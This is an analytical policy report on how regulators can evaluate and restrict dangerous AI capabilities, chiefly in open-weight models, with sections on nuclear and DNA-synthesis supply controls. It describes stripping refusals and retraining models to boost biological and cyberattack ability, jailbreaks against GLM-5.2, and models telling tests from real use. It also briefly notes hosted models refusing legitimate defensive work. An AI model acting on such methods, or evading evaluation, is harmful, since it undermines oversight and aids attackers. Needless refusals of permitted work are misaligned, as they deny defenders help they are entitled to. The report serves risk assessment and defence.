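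OpenAI classes a model's biological ability as "High" if the model gives beginners meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. It had already judged o3, one of its leading hosted models, to be below that level. The biology version of gpt-oss scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's benchmarks and below it on the others. In tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1-0528. The security training made little difference. Every version scored below o3, and no model completed a simulated network attack without hints.

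Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological ability available in open-weight models, and this finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. They did not retrain the rival open-weight models, which probably exaggerated gpt-oss's lead. But their training data were limited and their tools simple, so a determined attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did. They also made no comparison with people using only a search engine, so the study does not measure how much open-weight models had already added together. They advise weighing total risk as well as marginal risk.

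### Testing people as well as models

A model's benchmark score does not show whether a person can use what the model provides. A closer test compares the model's answers with what the same person could have found online. Adam Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, describes such a test in CTC Sentinel (2026). His team asked 27 models for help with terrorist activity, ran automated web searches on the same requests, and graded the difference. Fifteen models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond the public material. But even an accurate answer may be of little use to someone without the practical skill to follow it.

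In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory biology. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The developers' safety classifiers were off, and nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group had produced them.

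The main outcome was completion of the three central tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) succeeded. With only nine successes in total, this is weak evidence in either direction. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

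Hong and colleagues designed the trial for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, much higher than those they observed. They calculate that, at the observed rate without AI, the trial had a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. A regulator that treated "no significant difference" as a pass would miss 64 per cent of models that doubled a beginner's odds and 27 per cent of those that tripled them. In the previous section's example, waiting for a test was worthwhile only if the test wrongly passed fewer than about 29 per cent of dangerous capabilities. This trial would just meet that standard if the danger threshold were a tripling of the odds, but would fall far short if it were a doubling.

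The regulator would do better to decide beforehand how large an increase it could tolerate, and to pass a model only if the whole confidence interval lies below that limit. With a limit of 2, the models in this trial would not have passed, because the interval extends to 2.62. The trial would not have shown that they were dangerous either, and the regulator would need a larger trial or easier tasks to find out whether they were.

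The secondary results suggest that AI gave some help. In cell culture, one of the three central tasks, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, the researchers combined the tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is weaker evidence than an analysis chosen in advance would provide.

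Several features of the trial limit what a regulator can infer from it. The participants did not have to obtain materials, equip a laboratory or combine the steps into a complete project, all of which would make a real attempt harder. But they were inexperienced with AI, and a better-trained group might have gained more from it. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warn against using their estimate as a worst case, and the models they tested are now more than a year old.

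### Assessing a model that is already public

Governments also test models that developers have already released. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) dated three weeks later, judges that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. GLM-5.2 was about as capable in cyberattacks as Claude Opus 4.6, a hosted model that Anthropic had released in February. On a test of building working attacks from known software flaws, the model scored 21 per cent, compared with 38 per cent for the newer Opus 4.8 and 57 per cent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

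CAISI's own tests added to what Z.ai had reported, which included no results for cyberattack ability or safeguards. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly below Opus 4.6 on a private test that CAISI had written. Private questions are useful because a developer cannot have trained its model on them, deliberately or by accident.

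GLM-5.2 refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose, even when CAISI used published jailbreaks. It refused none of the ten tasks that involved building attacks without stating such a purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models, although CAISI did not grade whether the answers were correct. CAISI calls its safeguard results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it only tried different prompts and did not test a version with the refusals removed.

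The assessment compares GLM-5.2 with other models but does not specify an attacker or estimate what one could do without AI. To decide whether GLM-5.2 is dangerous, a regulator would still need to know whether Opus 4.6 was dangerous and why Anthropic thought it safe enough to offer. If the reason was partly that Anthropic could monitor and ban users, the same ability might be unacceptable in an open-weight model.

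### Measured ability and training compute

Testing for dangerous capabilities takes time and specialist staff, so a regulator cannot test every model. It often relies instead on a proxy, something easy to measure that tends to accompany the dangerous capability. In AI the usual proxy is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. If training a general-purpose model took more than 10²⁵ operations, the European Union's AI Act presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities, which bring extra duties. California's SB 53, a law on the transparency of AI developers, sets its threshold at 10²⁶.

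A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training begins, so the regulator can act before the model exists. The calculation requires no dangerous experiments, and the figure is hard to understate by much because large training runs need many chips. A capability test can begin only once the model exists, and testers may miss an ability because they lack skill or because, as Tse and colleagues note, leading models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

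Training compute is a poor measure of danger, however. A large model may be harmless, and a small one trained on genetic sequences may be more useful to a biological attacker than a much larger chatbot. A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, tried to account for this by setting the reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences a thousand times lower than the general one.

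The line also becomes outdated as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed to reach a given ability halves every year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 6 × 10²⁴ in four years, and a model with that ability would fall below the European line. Distillation from a larger model can produce the same result sooner. Developers can also improve results by letting a model work for longer on each question, which adds nothing to the training total.

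American export controls on computers had a similar problem in the 1990s. The government restricted sales of machines above a set speed and had to raise the limit repeatedly as ordinary computers overtook it. In 1999 Apple advertised a desktop computer as fast enough to fall under the controls. Nuclear regulators use a more durable proxy, classing uranium as highly enriched when at least 20 per cent of it is the isotope uranium-235. That threshold has lasted for decades because the physics of a nuclear weapon does not change.

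Capability thresholds can become obsolete too. A test stops being useful once every new model passes it, and public test questions end up in training data. The *CTC Sentinel* article describes a June 2026 American executive order that directed agencies to develop a classified process for testing cyber ability and to determine the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Secrecy keeps the questions out of training data, but it also prevents outsiders from checking where the line is. A developer can also keep its threshold and weaken the consequence of crossing it. *Silent Revision* (2026) records a developer that had promised not to release a model with a "high" result and later changed this to allow release with safeguards, noting the change in its log.

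A regulator can use training compute to decide which models to test and measured capabilities to decide what to do about them, as the AI Act partly does. A developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold may argue that it does not pose the risks the law covers, while the European Commission may designate a model below the threshold as posing them and may change the threshold. To catch distilled models, the regulator also needs a cheap preliminary test that it can run on any new model, however much compute its training used.

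### Ability gained after the test

The most serious mistake a regulator can make with these results is to treat them as permanent. A test measures what a model does on a particular day, with the testers' tools and methods. This matters most for open weights, which other people can keep improving after release. According to Hadley, British and American government testers found that the hosted version of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July 2026, eleven days after it began offering the model, and anyone can now alter the model they tested.

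A regulator can allow for this with a safety margin, refusing release at a lower score than the one it considers dangerous. For this reason, Tse and colleagues recommend lower thresholds for open-weight models than for hosted ones. The margin has to cover several kinds of improvement.

| Source of later improvement | Evidence | How testers can allow for it |
|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals | Wallace and colleagues brought refusals close to zero without reducing general ability | Test a version that does not refuse |
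| Further training | It raised gpt-oss's scores substantially in biology but hardly at all in cyberattacks | Retrain the model with the budget of a well-funded attacker |
| Better tools | Wallace and colleagues used simple tools and cite work in which more elaborate ones improved results | Use the best tools available and repeat the test when better ones appear |
| More attempts | Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach 75 per cent on professional security challenges | Measure success over many attempts, especially where an attacker can practise unseen |
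| More skilled users | Many of the beginners in the trial by Hong and colleagues made little use of the models' features | Include users with training |
| Outside information | Tse and colleagues note that a model trained without dangerous material can still use it if someone supplies it | Give the model relevant documents during the test |

The margin needed depends on where the model starts. On CAISI's ability scale, an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. That would raise one model's success rate from 2 per cent to about 17 per cent, and another's from 20 per cent to about 71 per cent. A fixed margin in percentage points large enough for the first model would therefore be too small for the second.

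Suppose a regulator considers a model dangerous once it can solve half of some set of tasks, and expects better tools and training to raise the odds of success by half each year. To stay below that threshold for two years, the model must solve no more than about 31 per cent of the tasks at release. For five years, the limit is about 12 per cent. If the testers have already retrained the model and given it good tools, its score includes some of the expected improvement, so the regulator can allow a higher one.

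Nobody can yet set such a rate with confidence. The gpt-oss study measured the improvement one team achieved with one model, and its results differed greatly between biology and cyberattacks. Tse and colleagues recommend new tests whenever the training data, training methods, tools or form of release change materially. Even after the weights are public, a new test can help warn defenders and correct the margin for the next model.

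Testers may also be unable to tell whether a model is below the danger threshold. Zhang quotes Anthropic's admission in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out Opus 4.6 helping moderately resourced state programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic added that clearly ruling out the next threshold might soon be "difficult or impossible" with its existing methods. The regulator then has to act on a range of probabilities, as in the previous section, and decide how much margin to allow.

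A hosted model's safety margin below the danger threshold only has to last until the next test, but an open-weight model's margin has to last until defences have made the capability much less dangerous, or until others could obtain an equivalent anyway. A regulator that expects an equivalent within six months can accept a much smaller margin than one that expects it in five years, so it needs to estimate that time before deciding which test result is good enough.

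## Estimating how soon others will have the capability anyway

A restriction keeps a capability from people only until they find a substitute, meaning another way to get something equivalent. The time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability is the preparation window, which Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, calls an "adaptation buffer". To estimate its length, a regulator has to work out which substitutes are possible, how fast each could arrive and who could use it.

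### Routes to a substitute

Other researchers may reach the same result on their own. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, devised the encryption method now known as RSA, which the agency kept secret. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found it independently four years later and published it. AI companies that use similar methods and chips can reach the same capability much closer together. In April 2026, AISI recorded some of its largest ever jumps in cyberattack ability in hosted models from two competing companies, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A regulator that had held back only one of them would have gained a few weeks at most.

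Theft may be the fastest route, because a thief gets the original and doesn't have to catch up in ability. Soviet spies obtained details of the American atomic bomb, but the Soviet Union still had to produce its own plutonium and did not test a bomb until 1949. Someone who steals an AI model's weights needs only enough computers to run them. A 2024 report on securing model weights by RAND, an American research organisation, counted 38 distinct ways of attacking them and described five levels of security, each meant to withstand more capable attackers, from amateurs up to the best-resourced state agencies. A regulator can use such levels to judge which attackers a company could keep out, but the rate of theft also depends on how often those attackers try. The public record is of little help in estimating that rate, since successful thieves have reason to keep quiet and the company may never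 notice.

Distillation requires access to a hosted model but not to its weights. Anthropic said in July 2026 that it takes much less computing than training a model from scratch. It also said distillation can bring China's leading models to within a few months of America's, but not level with them. According to Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate*, Anthropic has accused Moonshot, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen team of large distillation campaigns against Claude. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has made a similar accusation against Moonshot over Kimi K3, to which Moonshot had not responded. Anthropic competes with all four developers, and the US government is in a trade dispute with China, so a regulator would want to see account records before relying on either's accusations.

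Even if the accusations are true, they do not show how much time distillation saves. The blogger thezvi judges in *On Kimi K3* that Moonshot distilled Claude, probably the Fable model, but that this explains only part of K3's ability. Much of the rest comes from its size of 2.8 trillion parameters. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, so if the guess about Fable is right, a developer can gain something useful from distillation within weeks. Someone who only wants to use a hosted model may be able to buy access through an intermediary even sooner.

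A developer outside the regulator's jurisdiction may also publish the weights of an equivalent model, which gives everyone the capability at once. Regulators should not count on a long interval between the model's announcement and the release of its weights. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares five releases. OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2 264 days after announcing it in 2019, but the developers of Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss published weights the day they announced the models, and Moonshot took eleven days with K3. Commey chose the five to illustrate different approaches, so they do not indicate how often such releases happen.

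Finally, falling costs bring a published capability within reach of more people. RSA had little effect on ordinary users until the early 1990s, when personal computers became fast enough to run it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors for K3, so most individuals and small organisations cannot run it themselves. That barrier may not last long. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the leading models' performance within a year (*Open-weight models*). Prices already differ greatly between models of similar ability. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI estimated a cost of $12.50 a task for the hosted Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, though actual costs may differ from the advertised prices it used.

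### How far open-weight models lag

Testers usually measure the preparation window for AI by taking a new open-weight model, finding the first hosted model that performed as well, and counting the months between the two releases. Estimates by AISI, Epoch AI and CAISI (2026) range from 4 to 8 months.

| Tester | Type of test | Open-weight model | Lag behind hosted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | 70 separate cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
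| AISI, July 2026 | 70 separate cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated company network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Index of general ability | Best open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Nine tests in five fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
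| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Index of cyber ability | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's 70 tasks cover skills such as finding software flaws and attacking websites. The easiest need a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest usually need an expert with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the hosted models of four months earlier at every level of difficulty. On the simulated network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months earlier.

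AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. When a model stalls, the testers also cannot tell whether it lacks hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan. They made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so the real lag may be slightly shorter. In similar tests in 2025, AISI found a lag of 6 to 10 months, which suggests the preparation window for cyberattacks has shortened.

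CAISI estimates ability much as examiners compare students who have answered different questions. It gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model answers correctly with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ)). It then fits these values to all the results, giving equal weight to cyberattacks, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, scored 460 points higher, so its odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high.

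The choice of test questions explains part of the disagreement between estimates. On DeepSeek's published results, its model was about as capable as hosted models only two months old. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results and included private ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly matched Opus 4.6 on a public set of science questions (90 per cent against 91), but scored 44 per cent against 60 on CAISI's private programming test. GLM-5.2 also showed a wider gap on private questions. Tests can also exaggerate the lag because some companies that run open-weight models for customers do it badly. To check for this, CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on servers it chose and reproduced one of the developer's published scores.

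The lag also depends on the field. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about six months behind in general ability but only four months behind in cyberattacks. A regulator worried about biological weapons therefore cannot assume the cyber figure applies, and AISI warns against doing so.

An open-weight model can be only a few months behind hosted models and still be much less capable than the best of them. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on one general index, matching a hosted model from 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5, the best hosted model at the time, scored 60. The 3.4-month lag measures how long ago hosted models passed GLM-5.2's level, but it does not predict when an open-weight model will reach Fable's. That could take much longer if Fable was an unusually large advance.

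Kimi K3 shows how far first impressions of a model can differ from later tests. Fortune (2026) reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable until early 2027. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) noted that K3 had beaten Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at designing websites on Arena, which ranks models by users' preferences. A week after the announcement, British and American government testers published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 averaged 17 steps on the simulated network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Asked to turn 41 known browser flaws into working attacks, K3 never gained full control of the target, whereas the best American models did so in about 20 cases.

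The two institutes did not estimate a lag in months from these results. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* judged them consistent with AISI's range of 4 to 7 months, and thezvi guessed a six-month lag for K3's general ability. K3's cyber score is less certain than those of other models because it comes from a single set of 41 tasks. But K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and only four publicly released hosted models had completed it before. An attacker who can try repeatedly without detection may need only one success, so the average understates what K3 makes possible against a weakly defended network.

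Epoch AI's October estimate of 6 to 7 months for cyberattacks is at the long end of AISI's July range. The two organisations used different tests, so the later estimate does not show that the window has lengthened, but it gives a regulator no reason to assume that the window will keep getting shorter.

### Adding the routes together

These measurements cover models that somebody chose to publish, but a regulator also has to allow for theft and secret development. Commey provides a way to combine these routes. Suppose the routes are independent and each has a constant yearly rate of success, where a rate of 0.2 means one success every five years on average. After *t* years, the chance that a route with rate λ has not yet succeeded is e^(−λ*t*). The chance that no route has succeeded is the product of these terms, e^(−(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)*t*). The rates therefore add, and the average wait for the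 first substitute, in years, is 1 divided by their sum.

With illustrative yearly rates of 0.2 for theft, 0.5 for distillation and 0.8 for a foreign release, the total is 1.5 a year, so the average wait for the first of these events is 8 months. The table gives the effect of closing each route completely.

| Route closed | Sum of remaining rates | Average wait | Chance of a substitute within a year |
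|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 8 months | 78 per cent |
| Theft | 1.3 | 9 months | 73 per cent |
| Distillation | 1.0 | 12 months | 63 per cent |
| Theft and distillation | 0.8 | 15 months | 55 per cent |
| Foreign release | 0.7 | 17 months | 50 per cent |

At these rates, perfect security against theft would delay the spread by only about a month, because a foreign release or a distilled model will probably come first. Halving the rate of foreign release would delay it by almost three months. Security may still be worth more than the table suggests, because the other routes usually produce a weaker model than the original, and the thief may be a government that would use the model for attacks and never publish it.

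The combined rate also limits how long a regulator can spend on testing. In the worked example on how much evidence to require, waiting one period for a perfect test was better than immediate release only while the chance of a rival's release was below about 29 per cent. If every substitute counts as a rival's release, that chance reaches 29 per cent in just under three months at a combined rate of 1.5 a year, and in about six weeks at a rate of 3 a year (an average wait of four months). If defenders use the delay to halve the possible loss, the limit rises to about 62 per cent, and at a rate of 1.5 the regulator has between seven and eight months to test.

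Adding the rates is less reliable when one route depends on another. If Moonshot distilled Claude to build K3 and then published the weights, distillation and foreign release were two stages of the same event. Better protection against distillation would then also slow foreign releases. Suppose it closed the distillation route and also cut the rate of foreign release from 0.8 to 0.5. The remaining rates would add up to 0.7, and the average wait would be 17 months instead of 12. Export restrictions on advanced chips could similarly slow both independent development and foreign releases.

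A constant rate is also a rough approximation. With an average wait of 8 months, it implies a 12 per cent chance of a substitute in the first month. That is probably too high for independent development, since a developer starting from scratch has to train a model first. It may be too low for theft, which can happen before the original developer has announced anything. Commey suggests that later work should model each route with its own rate that changes over time.

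### Whether restriction delays attackers or defenders

Some people will get the capability much sooner than others, which an average wait doesn't show. A state intelligence agency may be able to steal weights or distil a hosted model, while a volunteer who maintains widely used software has to wait for a public release. If capable attackers find substitutes faster than defenders, a restriction delays the defenders more.

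Commey calculates the total time each group has the capability, counting later years for less. This total is λ ÷ (*r*(λ + *r*)), where λ is the group's yearly rate of finding a substitute and *r* is the discount rate. It rises with λ, so under restriction, attackers have more discounted time than defenders exactly when their rate is higher. In Commey's illustrative baseline, the rates are 0.95 for capable attackers and 0.70 for defenders, giving average waits of about 13 and 17 months. Individual waits vary, and at those rates the defenders would still find a substitute first about 42 per cent of the time.

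Immediate release has the opposite effect. At these rates, 61 per cent of the capable attackers and 50 per cent of the defenders would have a substitute after one year of restriction anyway. Release brings both figures to 100 per cent at once, so it adds 39 percentage points for the attackers and 50 for the defenders. If the capability is equally useful to both groups, release adds more for whichever group would have waited longer.

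This does not justify release, because it leaves out people who would never find a substitute on their own. Commey calls them opportunistic adversaries, attackers with few resources who use whatever is easy to get. Their rate without release is close to zero, so release adds almost 100 percentage points for them. If all three groups were the same size, and each unit of capability let attackers do as much harm as it let defenders do good, release would add 0.50 of protection and about 1.39 of harm. The balance could reverse if one defender's repair protected millions of computers. For a pathogen with no vaccine, defenders might gain very little.

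The capability may also be more useful for attack than for defence. Suppose attackers find substitutes at a rate of 2 a year and defenders at 0.5, but the capability is five times as useful to the attackers. After a year, release has still added slightly more to the attackers, 0.68 against 0.61. If defenders find substitutes faster, at a rate of 1.5 against 0.2 for attackers, release has added nearly four times as much to the attackers after a year, even if the capability is equally useful to both.

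A published model also cannot be withdrawn, which Commey treats as a one-time loss. When the most capable attacker already has a substitute, restricting the model does nothing to stop that attacker and may deprive defenders of a useful tool. Restriction is still justified if the harm it prevents others from causing, plus the one-time loss it avoids, outweighs the benefits of release.

Commey tested four policies on 2,048 combinations of assumptions: controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with few restrictions. Controlled access was best in 18 per cent of the combinations. Its share fell from 25 per cent where attackers were slowest to find substitutes to 13 per cent where they were fastest. But it rose from 2.5 per cent at the lowest level of opportunistic misuse to 38 per cent at the highest, so in this model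 the number of newly enabled attackers mattered more than how quickly capable attackers found substitutes. These shares are not probabilities, and they depend on the range of assumptions tested. The share for controlled access rose to 32 per cent when Commey widened the range and fell to 8 per cent when he narrowed it.

### Rates that nobody has measured

Commey's model also assumes that a substitute is either adequate or useless, and that people can use a published model as soon as it appears. Neither assumption holds for K3. It can replace leading models for designing websites but not for the hardest kinds of cyberattack, and few defenders have the 64 processors that Moonshot recommends. A regulator should therefore estimate a separate rate for each dangerous capability and each group of users.

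Nobody yet has the data to estimate this well. The release dates in the table of lags show when a model became available, but not when a particular attacker or hospital could use it. Commey lists several other unknowns, including how long defenders take to turn access into working protection, how many attackers would gain the capability only through a public release, and how much protection wider access would add. We also don't know how often hosted models refuse legitimate defensive work. Hugging Face's investigators met such refusals in July 2026, but we can't estimate a rate from one incident.

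Companies hold much of the missing evidence, and they have a financial interest in the answer. A company that sells access to a hosted model profits from restriction whether or not the restriction delays attackers, and one that publishes its weights may profit from wide adoption while other people are harmed by misuse. A regulator could require both kinds of company to report attempted thefts, suspected distillation and refusals of defensive work in a form that allows comparison.

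Until it has such records, a regulator can use a range of estimates. Lags of 4 to 8 months imply that published substitutes appear at a combined rate of 1.5 to 3 a year, not counting theft or secret development. The regulator should revise its estimate whenever a foreign developer publishes new weights or the cost of running a model falls sharply, since either can make a restriction useless against one group while it still works against another.

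## Controlling materials, equipment and services

A regulator can slow the arrival of a substitute by controlling something its makers need. Anyone can copy information, but a nuclear bomb also needs uranium or plutonium, a virus built from a published sequence needs DNA, and a large AI model needs thousands of processors. Makers have to get these things from suppliers, who can refuse to provide them.

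### What makes a control point work

Controls on supply work best when there are few suppliers and no easy substitute, a regulator can see purchases, and there is some way to tell legitimate buyers from others.

The number of suppliers matters because a determined buyer can try all of them. Suppose each supplier independently refuses a dangerous customer 95 per cent of the time. With three suppliers, the chance that all of them refuse is 0.95³, or about 86 per cent. With fifty, it is about 8 per cent.

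Restricting a good gives people a reason to look for substitutes, so a control that works well at first can weaken. A substitute may be another material, an older machine, or equipment the buyer makes at home. Controls also do nothing about goods that suppliers sold before the controls began.

Regulators can more easily detect purchases that are large, expensive and repeated. A reactor takes years to build and a satellite can photograph it, whereas a small parcel looks like any other.

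It is hard to pick out dangerous buyers when nearly all buyers are honest. If one order in 100,000 is malicious and a check wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest orders, staff will investigate about 1,000 honest orders for each malicious one. To tell them apart, staff need either a difference in the goods, such as uranium's enrichment level, or reliable information about the customer.

### Uranium and plutonium

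Nuclear weapons need fissile material, which is uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope a uranium weapon needs, and separating it from the nearly identical uranium-238 takes an industrial plant. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so a state has to make it in a reactor and then extract it from highly radioactive fuel.

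Designing a nuclear weapon is easier than making the material for it. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from published literature. Within three years they had a design that the laboratory considered credible, but they had no means of making the material.

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, point out that few states could enrich uranium or extract plutonium on an industrial scale, and that movements of reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists are fairly easy to notice. They see a clear line between peaceful and military use, because a power station can run on imported fuel. Under arrangements with the United States, nearly 50 countries receive fuel and agree not to enrich uranium themselves.

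The line between civil and military nuclear work is not always clear. France extracts plutonium from used fuel as part of its civil power programme, and enriching uranium for a power station already takes most of the work needed to reach weapon grade. A state that insists on making its own fuel may sincerely want only civil power and still end up close to being able to build a weapon.

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device containing plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which now has 48 member governments and keeps two lists of goods. One covers items made especially for nuclear use, such as reactors and centrifuges, which members sell only to states that accept international inspection. The other covers dual-use goods such as certain machine tools and high-strength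 metals. Members added this list in 1992, after inspectors discovered how much ordinary industrial equipment Iraq had bought for its secret nuclear weapons programme.

Each government applies the lists through its own export licences. Members tell each other when they refuse a sale, so that the buyer cannot simply turn to another country. The lists are not a treaty, and they depend on officials recognising what a shipment is for.

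The Khan network exploited that weakness. Khan began as a buyer for Pakistan, acquiring parts and materials from European companies, often before any list covered them. His associates later used the same contacts to supply Iran, Libya and North Korea. They concealed the final customer, traded through Dubai, where export controls were weak, and had parts made in countries outside the NSG. A factory in Malaysia made thousands of centrifuge components, which the company said it had believed were for the oil and gas industry. Each transaction could look harmless to the people handling it. Intelligence agencies eventually uncovered the network, and in October 2003 officials stopped a ship carrying the Malaysian components to Libya.

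R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that supply controls have a more fundamental weakness. In a 2014 article in *International Security*, he reviewed centrifuge development in twenty countries and found that small teams had often built a basic centrifuge without much foreign help, using industrial methods now widely available in developing countries. Centrifuge plants are also easier to hide than the older kind of enrichment plant, because they are smaller and use far less electricity. If Kemp is right, a state that accepts basic machines and makes them at home may need to buy very little on the NSG's lists. He concludes that preventing proliferation now depends more on whether states want weapons than on whether they can get the equipment.

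Building a working centrifuge is not enough to enrich uranium at scale, because a plant needs thousands of them running reliably together. Libya bought designs and parts for several years but never built a working plant. Pakistan, with stolen designs and European suppliers, began its enrichment programme in the mid-1970s and could make weapon-grade uranium by the mid-1980s. Iran obtained designs and parts from A. Q. Khan's network in 1987 but did not begin enriching uranium at its Natanz plant until 2006.

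Iran therefore took about ten years longer than Pakistan, which gives a rough idea of how long controls can delay a state that depends on imports. Some of Iran's delay had other causes, including the war with Iraq, technical failures and a period when Iran suspended the work. Kemp's evidence suggests a much shorter delay for a state that can make its own machines. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. There are nine today, but treaties and alliances account for much of that difference.

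### DNA made to order

A biologist who wants a gene can send its sequence as a text file to a company, which makes the DNA and mails it to them. The company can refuse an order even when the sequence is public.

Gene synthesis companies started checking orders before any law required it. According to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*, leading firms formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common procedure for screening sequences and customers, keeping records and reporting suspicious orders. The US government issued its first comprehensive guidance the following year.

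Screening software compares short stretches of a DNA order with databases of sequences from known organisms. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security describes the American framework of 2024, which used stretches of 200 nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA. If the closest match to a stretch, or to the protein it encodes, belonged to a regulated pathogen or toxin, the company treated the stretch as a sequence of concern. The framework exempted sequences that also occur in an unregulated organism, because dangerous microbes share many ordinary genes with harmless relatives. Without this exemption, companies would have stopped a great deal of routine research.

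Vaccine researchers also order sequences that produce a match, so the company checks who the customer is and whether the work is plausible. American health department guidance, summarised in ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, also recommends checking anyone who later receives the material. These checks meet the condition about legitimate buyers fairly well, because most researchers work for an institution that can vouch for them.

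Not every provider screens its orders and customers. One that does must pay for software and staff, and may lose business to one that doesn't. Sentinel Bio, which funds work in this field, set targets for 2030 in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026). It wants more than 80 per cent of providers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants enough secrecy that a malicious buyer can't find out which providers would let an order through.

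The secrecy matters because a buyer who knows which providers don't screen can order from them and never be caught. If 80 per cent of providers screen, and those that do catch nine dangerous orders in ten, a buyer who picks a provider at random has a 72 per cent chance of being caught. A buyer who tries three at random has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one order through, but also a 98 per cent chance that at least one provider notices. Even with good coverage, therefore, much of the protection comes from providers reporting suspicious orders and somebody acting on the reports.

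Software that checks for resemblance to known pathogens can also miss a different sequence that has the same function. AI protein-design tools have made this more likely because they can propose new sequences for a protein that may keep its function. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that the screening tools in use did not reliably detect such redesigned versions of dangerous proteins. The team did not make the proteins, so the study did not establish how many would have been harmful. Before publishing, the researchers worked with the makers of the screening tools to update the software. Detection improved greatly for the versions most likely to work, although the updated tools still missed some.

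American rules were moving in the same direction. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, explains that from 13 October 2026 companies were to look for sequences that are dangerous because of their function. The government had not issued its promised guidance on how to do this eleven days before the deadline, and it replaced the whole framework three weeks after it.

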